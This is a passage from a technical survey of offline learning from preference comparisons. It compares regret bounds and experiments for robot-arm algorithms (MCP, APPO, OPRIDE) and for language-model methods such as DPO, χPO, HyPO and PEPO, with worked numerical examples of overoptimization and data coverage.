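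Wang and Zhou set the weight λ₂ in proportion to r_max √(C_P M_P). A developer can't calculate λ₂ in advance, because M_P depends on the policies MCP produces with that weight.

M_P seems to come from the proof, though, rather than the problem. Wang and Zhou discard the penalty on the worst-case model early in their proof. Kang and Oh keep the corresponding penalty on rewards and use it to cancel the worst-case reward's error. The same step would remove M_P from MCP's bound if λ₂ were at least r_max C_P(π) and E₂ measured the full distance between the two distributions of next states.

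Keeping the penalty would also repair the reward part of the proof. That part applies an accuracy bound to the worst-case reward, but the bound holds for rewards that fit the labels well, and the worst-case reward may not. If λ₁ is at least C_R(π), the penalty cancels the excess error. As stated, however, the theorem only requires λ₁ to be at most of order C_R(π), which allows λ₁ = 0.

### What "any comparator" means in one run

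Wang and Zhou write that MCP can compete with any policy the data cover. But their theorem sets the weights from the comparator's coefficients, so MCP has to be run again for a different comparator.

The cost is easiest to see with known transitions and exact optimization. Let ε be the average absolute error of r̂ on the recorded pairs. The true reward then has a penalty of λε, and a comparator with coefficient C(π) ≤ λ loses at most a further C(π)ε, so

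J(π̂) ≥ max over π with C(π) ≤ λ of [J(π) − (C(π) + λ)ε].

One run competes with many policies at once, but the weight needed for the policy with the worst data coverage loosens the regret bound against all the others.

Take the three responses with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and true rewards 0, 1 and 1.5. If the class allows any rewards, the coefficient for always giving response a is 1/(2μ(a)), or 1.28 for B and 50 for C. For the behaviour distribution the reward errors cancel, leaving only λε. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed values are:

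| Comparator | True value | FREEHAND | Penalty with λ = 1.3 | Penalty with λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour distribution | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| Always B | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Always C | 1.5 | 1.43 | None | 0.50 |

A weight large enough to include always-C lowers the best guarantee from 0.97 to 0.50. FREEHAND guarantees 1.43 at the same accuracy and doesn't require choosing a comparator.

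With λ = 1.3, the best policy under this objective has regret of about 0.48 against always-C, even with unlimited data. Lowering C's reward by one point adds 1.3 × 0.0198, or about 0.026, to the penalty, since 1.98% of pairs compare C with another response. It also reduces the policy's advantage over μ by the policy's probability of C minus 0.01. When the policy gives C more than 3.6% of the time, this reduction exceeds the added penalty, so the worst-case reward for C falls as far as the class allows. The best policy therefore gives C 3.6% of the time and B otherwise.

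Wang and Zhou's corollary on safe policy improvement has the same limitation. Its bound on regret against the behaviour distribution is of order

r_max κ/√n + r_max H M_P/√n.

FREEHAND has no reward error here, but MCP penalises the true reward whenever it differs from r̂. The corollary treats λ₁ as a constant, which suits the behaviour distribution because its C_R is 1. If λ₁ is set to 50 to compete with always-C, the reward error against the behaviour distribution could reach 50ε.

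MCP chooses each action from the current state alone, and the proof of its optimization bound uses a lemma for rewards that add up over steps. If the reward depends on the whole trajectory, MCP may not match a comparator whose choices also depend on its earlier actions, unless the state records those actions.

### Results on eight robot-arm tasks

Both papers test their algorithms on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The recordings come from agents that succeeded about half the time on average. Each comparison pairs two 25-step segments, and a program labels them by comparing their total true rewards, recording a tie if the totals differ by 12.5 or less. Wang and Zhou refer to real human feedback in their introduction but describe these computed labels in their appendix. Since the labels have no random errors, they do not follow the Bradley–Terry model that the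 theorems assume.

The main baseline, MR, learns a reward for each step from the comparisons and then runs a standard offline algorithm. The table gives success rates in percent with 500 comparisons. The last column shows results for the same algorithm with the true rewards.

| Task | MR | APPO | MCP | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 10.1 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 88.3 |
| Button press with wall | 0.3 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 56.3 |
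| Box close | 29.1 | 18.2 | 7.2 | 93.4 |
| Sweep | 87.0 | 26.8 | 11.5 | 98.3 |
| Sweep into | 28.4 | 24.1 | 33.1 | 78.8 |
| Dial turn | 61.4 | 81.0 | 38.7 | 75.4 |
| Drawer open | 98.0 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Lever pull | 79.3 | 75.8 | 80.3 | 98.5 |

Wang and Zhou rank six algorithms on each task, with 500 and with 1,000 comparisons. MCP has the best average rank, at 2.25, against 2.81 for APPO and 2.88 for MR. They describe this as the best mean performance, but APPO has a higher average success rate over the same 16 tests, at 55.0%, against 51.2% for MCP and 50.0% for MR. The two measures can disagree because ranks ignore the size of a lead. MCP is ahead of APPO by 0.2 points on the task of pressing a button with a wall, where the standard deviations are 10.6 and 21.0, and behind it by 42 points on the dial task.

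The comparison is also uneven because Wang and Zhou ran MCP with three random seeds and took the baseline results from earlier papers, whereas Kang and Oh had used five seeds for APPO.

MCP's success rate on the sweep task is 11% with 500 comparisons and 21% with 1,000, although the agents that produced the recordings succeeded about half the time on average. The learned policy may therefore be worse at this task than those agents were, but we can't check directly because neither paper gives the recordings' success rate for each task.

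Success rate also differs from regret, because a policy can earn reward for partial progress without completing the task. Wang and Zhou report total reward for two other simulated robots. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the policy trained on true rewards earned 3,007, MCP 2,214, MR 1,941 and APPO 1,638. Regret against the policy trained on true rewards was therefore 793 for MCP, 1,066 for MR and 1,369 for APPO. On a humanoid robot, the regrets were 941, 1,086 and 1,307, respectively.

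Neither paper measures a coverage coefficient, so the experiments can't show whether poor coverage of good behaviour explains MCP's failure on the sweep task. In one extra dataset in Kang and Oh's paper, however, an expert policy with added noise supplied one-twelfth of the trajectories, so that policy's trajectory density ratio is at most 12. On the dial task with this dataset, APPO succeeded 32% of the time with 500 comparisons and 39% with 1,000, compared with 16% and 26% for MR. Kang and Oh don't report how often the noisy expert succeeded, so the regret bound against that policy remains untested even on this dataset.

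### Ablations, label noise and tuning

Wang and Zhou removed parts of MCP one at a time on the lever task with 1,000 comparisons. The policy made little progress when they removed either the reward penalty or the transition penalty. When they stopped subtracting the reference value, results varied widely between runs. A version that used a value function instead of simulation improved at first and then got worse.

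They attribute the failures without penalties to over-optimism. But removing a penalty lets the minimization range more freely over rewards and transitions, which makes the objective more pessimistic. More likely, the failures occur because the labels hardly influence the policy when there is no penalty on rewards.

On the drawer task, Wang and Zhou flipped each label with a set probability. Both MCP and MR got worse as that probability rose, but MCP declined more slowly. This is some evidence that MCP is robust to label noise, though it comes from one task and three seeds.

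The weights mattered more on some tasks than others. As λ₁ rose from 0.3 to 10, success on the sweep-into task fell from 34% to 20%. The best weights differed between that task and the drawer task, and MCP's main results with 1,000 comparisons match the best scores from these tests. Wang and Zhou therefore seem to have tuned the weights for each task by testing policies in the simulator, which a developer with only recorded data couldn't do. Kang and Oh used one weight for all their main APPO results.

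The tested programs also differ from those analyzed in the theorems. In MCP, simulations run for only about two steps, training adds a penalty for departing from recorded actions, and the program returns the last policy instead of a random one. APPO uses the recorded next state in place of a transition model. These changes make training practical (100,000 steps took 34 minutes for MCP and 37 for APPO), but the regret bounds do not apply to the modified programs.

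### Choosing which pairs to label

APPO and MCP use comparisons that have already been made. The algorithm in *OPRIDE*, a paper from April 2026, starts with unlabelled trajectories and chooses which pairs a judge should compare. It trains several reward models on the labels collected so far, and a value function for each model. It then selects the pair of trajectories whose estimated difference in value varies most across the value functions.

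Using values instead of rewards focuses the labels on decisions that affect the best policy. Suppose two actions have very uncertain rewards but both lead to a dead end, while other actions lead to states with high returns. Comparing the first two would improve the reward model without changing the best policy. On the sweep task, selecting pairs by disagreement about values scored 78.5, compared with 18.2 for disagreement about rewards.

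The regret bound for pairs chosen from a fixed dataset is of order

√(C_B/m)/(1 − γ) + √(d/(n(1 − γ))) + √(C_S/(m(1 − γ))),

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the judge. Here m is the number of recorded trajectories, n is the number of labels, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. C_B measures how much larger the errors in value functions can be under the optimal policy than on the data. C_S is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability of a state and the data's. The number d, called the Eluder dimension, measures how many comparisons can each reveal something new about the reward. For linear rewards it is roughly the number of features.

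More labels reduce only the term that contains n. If this term is 0.3 and the other two add up to 0.1, nine times as many labels would reduce the total from 0.4 to 0.2, but even unlimited labels would leave 0.1. Halving that remainder takes four times as many trajectories. If C_S is infinite because the data don't include a state that the optimal policy visits, more trajectories from the same source don't help either, and the developer has to record different behaviour.

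The bound needs an extra assumption about how the data arose. The paper omits the proof of the term with C_S, and a version of the earlier two-action dataset contradicts the theorem as stated. In this version, the second-step rewards are larger by a factor of 1/γ to offset the discount, so every comparison is still a tie whichever action is better. All the coefficients are finite, but the regret is at least γ for one of the two possible rewards, however many labels and trajectories the learner has. Assuming that the data come from a Markov policy would rule out this example.

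In the experiments, scores levelled off as the number of labels grew, as the bound predicts. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50 with 10 labels to 79 with 30, but only to 80 with 100. On a disassembly task, the scores for the same label counts were 27, 36 and 38. A noisy scripted policy supplied 5% of the 1,000 trajectories in each dataset, so its density ratio is at most 20 and the datasets cover at least one purposeful policy.

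Some of the performance doesn't come from the labels. With every reward set to zero, the same offline algorithm scored 57.5 on a pushing task, compared with 59.1 when it used ten chosen comparisons. The labels made a large difference on the sweep task, where the score was 29.0 with zero rewards and 78.5 with the comparisons.

Testing whether a plateau comes from too few trajectories requires adding trajectories while keeping the labels fixed. Kang and Oh did this with 1,000 comparisons and found that APPO's success rate changed gradually with the size of the dataset, while MR's fluctuated. *OPRIDE* doesn't include such an experiment.

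## Language models trained directly on preferences

The robot algorithms fit a reward or value function and then search for a policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on comparisons, adjusts the policy's probabilities to fit the labels, without a separate reward model. DPO is close to a greedy method, and its regret guarantee requires all-policy coverage. χPO, which changes one function in DPO's formula, has a regret bound that depends only on coverage of the comparator.

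### How DPO works

For a language model, each record holds a prompt x, two responses and a label. Training starts from a reference policy πref, usually a model that developers have already trained to imitate good responses. Most theorems assume that πref also produced the recorded responses, so μ = πref.

Before DPO, developers fitted a reward r̂ to the comparisons and then searched for the policy that maximizes

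E_π[r̂(x, a)] − β KL(π‖πref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a|x)/πref(a|x)) over the responses that π gives, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, set out how DPO reaches the same policy in one stage:

1. For any reward r, the best policy under this objective is π(a|x) = πref(a|x) e^(r(x, a)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
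2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, a) = u(x, a) + β log Z(x), where u(x, a) = β log(π(a|x)/πref(a|x)).
3. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels from the reward gap. The Bradley–Terry probability of preferring a⁺ to a⁻ is therefore σ(u(x, a⁺) − u(x, a⁻)).
4. DPO chooses the policy that makes the recorded labels most probable under this formula.

The quantity u(x, a) is DPO's implicit reward. DPO treats it as exact, however few comparisons support it.

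### Rare responses and overoptimization

Suppose πref is the behaviour distribution from the earlier 50-pair example, which gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the true rewards are again 0, 1 and −1. With the same limit on the size of the rewards, the best fit puts B 1.04 above A and C, which won its only comparison, 2.8 above A. DPO then gives these policies:

| β | Probability of C | Fitted value relative to A | True value |
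|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 42.1% | 1.68 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 99.4% | 2.79 | −0.99 |

As β falls, the fitted value keeps rising, but the true value rises slightly and then falls sharply. A developer who watched only the fitted value would miss this overoptimization. Without the limit on rewards, C's fitted reward would be infinite, so DPO would give C all the probability at every β.

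If a response is missing from the data, the DPO loss doesn't constrain its probability. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* illustrates this with a dataset in which response a beats response b once. The loss is lowest when b has probability zero, no matter how the policy divides the remaining probability between a and an unseen response c. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that even with unlimited comparisons from the same distribution, the loss doesn't determine the policy on responses that have zero probability under that distribution.

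### The coverage DPO needs

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs global coverage, which means that for some number C_glo, no policy gives any response more than C_glo times its probability under πref. Since a policy can give any single response every time, πref must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses, so C_glo must be at least that large.

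Their proof that global coverage is necessary uses three responses, and πref only ever produces the first two. Suppose the implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for both. The difference between their rewards is still correct, so the error doesn't show up in any comparison. But with β = 0.1, each of these two responses gets only e^(−1), or about 37%, of its proper probability. The remaining 63% of the probability goes to the third response, which may be arbitrarily bad.

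A real language model gives no response a probability of exactly zero, but this offers little protection. If πref gave the third response a probability of one in a billion, an implicit reward of about 2 would raise it to 63%.

When global coverage holds, Song and colleagues bound DPO's regret by a constant times C_glo √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses from πref. (They measure regret with the KL penalty included.)

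### Sampling from the model during training

The older two-stage method samples responses from the current policy during training and can compute the KL penalty on them, whereas DPO uses only recorded responses. The sampling needs no new preference labels because the fitted reward scores the samples.

Song and colleagues show that if the fitted rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the two-stage policy's KL divergence from πref is at most 2R′/β, so the data need to cover only policies within that bound. This condition is weaker than global coverage but can still be demanding. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20, and a policy with that divergence can make a response e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as it is under πref. Song and colleagues concede that their DPO counterexample also applies to the two-stage method if the fitted reward can be unbounded. They conjecture that a KL penalty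 is too weak to give a guarantee under single-policy coverage.

Song and colleagues' algorithm, HyPO, adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the model. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while DPO won 44.4%. HyPO's KL divergence from πref was also lower, at 49 compared with 69 for DPO. HyPO still did worse than the two-stage method, so they accept that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of sampling.

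Two later papers point to other causes. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO, a method that samples from the model during training. DPO models broke down at low β, but GRPO produced correctly formatted output every time, even with β = 0. Because that run had no KL penalty, the penalty can't explain its stability. A simpler explanation is that GRPO scores every response the model samples, including kinds that the dataset lacks.

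In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments on methods that repeat DPO in rounds and found that much of their advantage comes from the separate preference model they use to label new responses. An offline learner can use such a model too. Zhang's algorithm trains one on the recorded comparisons and replaces each hard label with the model's estimated probability.

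*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports that methods using the model's own responses clearly outperform purely offline ones, but that the quality and diversity of those responses often limit the methods' performance.

### When moving away from the data is right

Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Song and colleagues show that this apparent failure can be correct when responses share features. Suppose three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). With true weights of 1 and 10, their rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the reverse order, which would make the third response the worst.) The data compare only the first two responses. The third differs from the first in the same direction as the second does, but by twice as much, so the learner can infer that the third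 is the best and shift probability to it from the other two.

In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, both DPO and the two-stage method raised the probability of the best response, even though it wasn't in the data. Without shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but the data contained no information about which of them were good.

### χPO's change to the formula

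Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace one function in DPO. Let z = π(a|x)/πref(a|x). DPO's implicit reward is β log z, and χPO's is

β φ(z), where φ(z) = z + log z.

The learner again maximizes the likelihood of the labels, but first clips each implicit reward gap to the range [−2R_max, 2R_max], where true rewards range from 0 to R_max.

The extra z makes large increases in probability much harder to justify. To raise C from 1% to 100%, DPO needs its implicit reward to rise by 4.6β, while χPO needs a rise of 103.6β. With the same fitted rewards as before, the two methods compare as follows:

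| β | DPO, true value | χPO, probability of C | χPO, true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.4% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 4.2% | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | −0.99 | 9.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | −1.00 | 17.6% | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | −1.00 | 33.9% | 0.32 |

DPO doesn't get much above 0.50 on this dataset at any β, because a penalty strong enough to keep C unlikely also keeps the policy from favouring B. χPO reaches about 0.75, but the misleading label still affects it, and at β = 0.05 it does worse than the reference policy.

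### Why a chi-squared penalty measures uncertainty

DPO's formula comes from a KL penalty, and χPO's comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to it,

D_χ²(π‖πref) = ½ E_πref[(π(a|x)/πref(a|x) − 1)²].

This penalty is directly related to coverage. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by C(π), the average of π(a|x)/πref(a|x) over responses drawn from π, which equals 1 + 2D_χ²(π‖πref). For a policy that always gives one response, C(π) is one divided by that response's reference probability, as before. For a policy that mixes responses, C(π) can be much smaller than the largest ratio. For example, a policy that gives response C 10% of the time and response B otherwise has a largest ratio of 10 but an average of 3.1.

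By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error in reward gaps under π is at most √C(π) times the root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs. A pessimistic penalty has to grow at least as fast as this possible error. The table shows what happens for a policy that always gives one response:

| Response's probability under πref | Possible error, as a multiple of the error on the data | KL divergence | C(π) |
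|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of C(π), so the possible error outgrows it for rare enough responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a policy trained with a KL penalty can be about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy to give a particular response. With χPO's penalty, the limit on this ratio is on the order of 1 + R_max/β, or 11.

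χPO keeps the KL term for a technical reason. Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and then step 2 of the DPO derivation can't recover their rewards. The logarithm keeps every probability positive.

### χPO's regret bound

The theorem measures regret in true reward, without a penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparator satisfies

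J(comparator) − J(π̂) ≤ c [G √(C/n) + βC + G²/(βn)], where G = V_max e^(2R_max) √(log(|Π|/δ)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | The comparator's coverage coefficient C(π) |
| n | Number of comparisons |
| β | Strength of the penalty |
| R_max | Upper limit on the true reward |
| V_max | Largest gap between two implicit rewards for the same prompt, over all policies in the class |
| \|Π\| | Number of policies in the class |
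| δ | Probability that the bound fails |
| c | A numerical constant |

The factor e^(2R_max) plays the role of κ in the earlier bounds. The theorem also assumes that πref produced the responses, that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy class contains the best policy under the mixed penalty.

If β is proportional to G/√(nC), all three terms are of order G√(C/n), so the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to C. A developer who doesn't know C can set β in proportion to G/√n, and the bound is then of order GC/√n for every comparator at once. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the policy class comes from a class of bounded rewards, a single β achieves the better rate for all comparators, but they don't know how to find it from data.

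The reference policy πref has C = 1, so if β is of order G/√n, the learned policy is worse than πref by at most about G/√n. FREEHAND's guarantee relative to its reference distribution has no such error when the learner can evaluate that distribution exactly.

The constants are large. The full version of the theorem gives a regret bound of 68G√(C/n) for a well-chosen β. With R_max = V_max = 1, 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.5 against a comparator with C = 2.6 would take about 26 million comparisons.

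### How the proof works

The proof treats χPO as a method that fits a reward r̂, namely its own implicit reward.

1. Choosing the most likely policy is the same as choosing the most likely implicit reward. The standard maximum likelihood argument therefore limits the root-mean-square error of r̂'s clipped gaps on pairs from πref. Its order is R_max e^(2R_max) √(log(|Π|/δ)/n).
2. For any policy π, the average error in reward gaps is at most √C(π) times this error, multiplied by 2V_max/R_max to allow for the clipping. Call the product √C(π) ε, so that ε has order G/√n.
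3. The learned policy π̂ maximizes the expected value of r̂ minus the mixed penalty. This holds because r̂ is β times the derivative of the penalty at π̂, so the gain in reward from any small change in π̂ exactly offsets the added penalty. π̂ therefore scores at least as well as the comparator on this objective.
4. The regret is then at most the amount by which the objective undervalues the comparator plus the amount by which it overvalues π̂. The first is of order √C ε + βC.
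5. The second is at most √C(π̂) ε − βC(π̂)/2, apart from a small constant multiple of β. However large C(π̂) is, this difference can't exceed ε²/(2β).

The last step removes the learned policy's coverage from the bound. A KL penalty would subtract only a multiple of log C(π̂), which can't offset √C(π̂).

Huang and colleagues also analyse a two-stage version that fits an explicit reward and applies a smoothed chi-squared penalty. Its bound has R_max in place of V_max, but the method needs extra prompts and must sample from the policy during training.

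### Summarization experiments

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, using a model with one billion parameters and about 93,000 training comparisons. They used GPT-4o to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
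| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

χPO and DPO perform about equally at the usual setting, shown in the first row. χPO tolerates long training and a weak penalty, which severely degrade DPO's performance. But χPO's best result is hardly better than DPO's, so a developer who can test many settings would gain little from using χPO here.

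The experiment differs from the theory in two ways. Huang and colleagues found the z term unstable in training, so they tried weaker versions such as z^(1/4), and they also tried different weights on the logarithm. For each β, they chose among four combinations of these settings, a round of tuning that DPO didn't get. Their list of settings suggests that only the second row used the full z term. They say the weaker versions also have single-policy guarantees, with slower rates, but they don't write out the proof.

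The responses also didn't come from πref. The comparisons date from 2020 and the language model from 2023.

### When another model wrote the responses

This mismatch is common in practice. Barla and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with responses from many models, including GPT-4. A developer who trains a smaller model on it can't compute the probabilities that GPT-4 gave its responses. χPO's penalty then measures distance from πref, which may be a poor guide to which responses the data cover. Barla and colleagues note that χPO's guarantee requires the data to come from πref.

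Their alternative, PEPO, trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the dataset. The final policy bases each response's probability on the lowest that any of these policies gives it, after an adjustment for scale, so a response needs support from all of them. When there are finitely many prompts and responses, PEPO's guarantee requires only single-policy coverage and does not depend on knowing the data distribution.

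To answer a prompt, the program draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others. Answering takes longer when the members disagree. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO consistently improved on DPO for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and also did well with 34 billion.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) studies data that include ratings as well as comparisons and finds the same contrast between penalties. The chi-squared version of its method has a single-policy guarantee and needs the data to come from πref. The KL version is strictly worse in the worst case.

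### Pessimism from a supervised loss

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* obtains pessimism by adding a standard supervised loss to DPO. Its theoretical algorithm looks for the policy with the best worst case, where an adversary picks the reward r that minimizes

η (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π‖πref)) + (loss of r on the labels).

The baseline can be the distribution of preferred responses in the data, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. If the order of the two optimizations doesn't matter, the learner can find the best policy for each reward first. The best value of E_π[r] − β KL is then β log Z, averaged over prompts. Writing the baseline's reward in terms of the policy, as in step 2 of DPO, produces another β log Z that cancels this one. The objective becomes

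DPO loss + ηβ × (average of −log π(a|x) over baseline responses),

apart from a constant. The second term is the usual loss for imitating the baseline. In the dataset where a beats b once, it raises the probability of a to 1 and leaves none for the unseen c.

The regret bound for the theoretical algorithm holds against any covered comparator and is of order

[(1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) √(log(N/δ)) + KL(comparator‖πref)]/√n.

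Here R bounds the reward, N measures the size of the reward class, and C is FREEHAND's coefficient, which is at most about the square root of the density ratio. The bound contains C² where FREEHAND's has C. χPO's bound worsens similarly when the developer sets β without knowing the comparator's coverage.

The practical algorithm has this guarantee only if the order of optimization doesn't matter. That is true for convex reward classes, such as linear ones, but not in general for neural networks.

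Huang and colleagues show how it can fail with an example in which one common response is safe and two rare ones have unknown rewards. The class has two candidates, each of which makes a different rare response the best and the other worthless. With a probability of at least 6%, the data contain neither rare response. The worst-case policy would then mostly choose the safe response, but the practical algorithm must select one candidate, and when β is small it puts much of its weight on the rare response that candidate makes best. A convex class would also contain the average of the two candidates, which gives all three responses the same reward and so leads to the safe one.

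With a large β, the penalty keeps the policy too close to πref. In a two-prompt version of the problem, regret is at least of order 1/log n for every β, both for DPO and for DPO with the supervised loss. χPO's regret on the same problem shrinks like 1/√n. Starting from n = 1,000 comparisons, halving 1/√n takes a total of 4,000, while halving 1/log n takes a million.

### Which losses and base policies work

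DPO has many variants, and Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse a large group of them together. Each method computes how much more the policy favours the preferred response than a base policy does,

z = log(π(a⁺|x)/b(a⁺|x)) − log(π(a⁻|x)/b(a⁻|x)),

and minimizes a loss that depends on z. The base policy b need not be πref.

| Method | Loss | Base policy |
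|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic, log(1 + e^(−βz)) | πref |
| IPO | Squared, (z − τ)² | πref |
| CPO | Logistic | Uniform |
| SLiC-HF | Hinge, max(τ − z, 0), plus an imitation term | Uniform |

Their comparator is the policy in the class that minimizes the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO with Bradley–Terry judges, this is the best policy under the KL-penalized objective, not the one with the highest reward. They bound the KL divergence from the comparator to the learned policy rather than regret, but if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, regret against this comparator is at most R_max √(KL/2).

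The proof has three steps. First, if the loss is sufficiently curved, a policy with nearly the lowest loss must have nearly the right log-probability gaps on the data. Second, if the data cover the comparator, the gaps are also nearly right on the comparator's responses. Third, the proof bounds the error from rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

This theorem requires coverage of only the comparator, yet it applies to DPO. It doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because Agarwal and colleagues assume a limit on how negative the log-probability of any response can be. This assumption rules out responses that πref never gives. The last step of the proof introduces a factor that grows exponentially with this limit, so rare responses still weaken the bound.

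The squared loss does better under the theorem because its curvature is constant. The logistic loss flattens as z grows, so large errors in z hardly change it, and it keeps falling as z increases. But the squared loss corresponds to a model in which the probability of preferring a response is linear in the reward gap, and Agarwal and colleagues consider this model less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

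The experiments compared both losses and two base policies on TL;DR, using a 770-million-parameter model, and a Gemini model judged the summaries. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it rose about as fast and stayed high. By the end, the average z was about 73 for the logistic loss and below 5 for the squared loss, and the measured curvatures were about 0.0007 and 2, respectively. With the squared loss, using πref as the base policy gave slightly but consistently better results than using a uniform one.

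IPO's squared loss prevents z from growing without limit, but it doesn't provide information about responses missing from the data. Song and colleagues prove that IPO also fails without global coverage.

Evidence from school mathematics problems is weaker. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on this task, with five seeds per method. IPO scored 52.4% and DPO 49.8%, a difference that isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. CPO, which replaces πref with a uniform base policy, scored 51.4%, so dropping the reference policy didn't clearly hurt performance on this task.

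## Regret with a penalty for departing from the reference policy

DPO and the older two-stage method both aim to maximize reward minus a KL penalty, so theorems about language models often include the penalty in the regret. This makes the comparator easier to match, and regret can shrink like 1/n, whereas regret in true reward usually shrinks like 1/√n. Converting a penalized guarantee into one about true reward generally gives the slower rate again.

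### The penalized objective and its best policy

The penalized value of a policy is

J_β(π) = J(π) − β KL(π‖πref).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that πref rarely gives.

The policy with the highest penalized value, π_β, multiplies each reference probability by e^(r*(x, a)/β) and rescales. Penalized regret is J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂).

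The density ratio of π_β is at most e^(range/β), where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. The ratio also can't exceed one divided by the response's reference probability. In the three-response example, with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5, this is the tighter limit for C at small β:

| β | Probability of C under π_β | True value of π_β | KL divergence | Largest density ratio | Ceiling e^(1.5/β) |
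|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.66 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.86 | 0.43 | 5.5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 23.6% | 1.11 | 1.21 | 24 | 1,808 |
| 0.1 | 79.2% | 1.40 | 3.33 | 79 | 3.3 million |

The data always cover π_β to some extent, but coverage can be very poor when β is small. In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) index their coverage coefficient by the penalty strength because the comparator, and so its coverage, changes with the penalty.

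Coverage stays finite partly because π_β gives little probability to responses that are very rare under πref. If πref produces an excellent response once in a billion times, π_β with β = 0.1 and a reward range of 1 produces it at most about 0.002% of the time. A learner that never finds this response can still have almost no penalized regret.

### Why an error in reward enters squared

Rewriting r* in terms of π_β, as in step 2 of the DPO derivation, turns penalized regret into a KL divergence:

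J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) = β KL(π̂‖π_β).

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves the same identity for tasks with many steps, where the divergence compares whole trajectories.

Penalized regret is therefore never negative, even when π̂ earns more true reward than π_β. At β = 0.5, always-C earns 0.64 more true reward than π_β but has a penalized regret of 1.45.

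The identity also explains the faster rate. KL(π̂‖π_β) has its minimum at π̂ = π_β, so moving π̂ slightly away from π_β increases the KL in proportion to the square of the move. Suppose πref gives two responses equally often, the better one's true reward is higher by 0.05, and the fitted reward puts the other ahead by 0.05. The greedy policy chooses the worse response and loses 0.05. With β = 1, the penalized learner gives the better response 48.75% of the time, compared with 51.25% under π_β, and its penalized regret is about 0.00125. If both gaps were half as large, the greedy loss would halve, but the penalized regret would fall to a quarter. Since reward errors shrink like 1/√n, the penalized regret shrinks like 1/n.

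Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turned this into a bound. If the learner fits r̂ and uses the best penalized policy for it, then

penalized regret ≤ (1/β) × (variance of r̂ − r* under π_γ).

Here π_γ is the policy that maximizes the penalized objective for some reward between r* and r̂. The bound contains a variance because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards changes neither policy. This also makes the bound suitable for comparison data.

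### From all-policy to single-policy coverage

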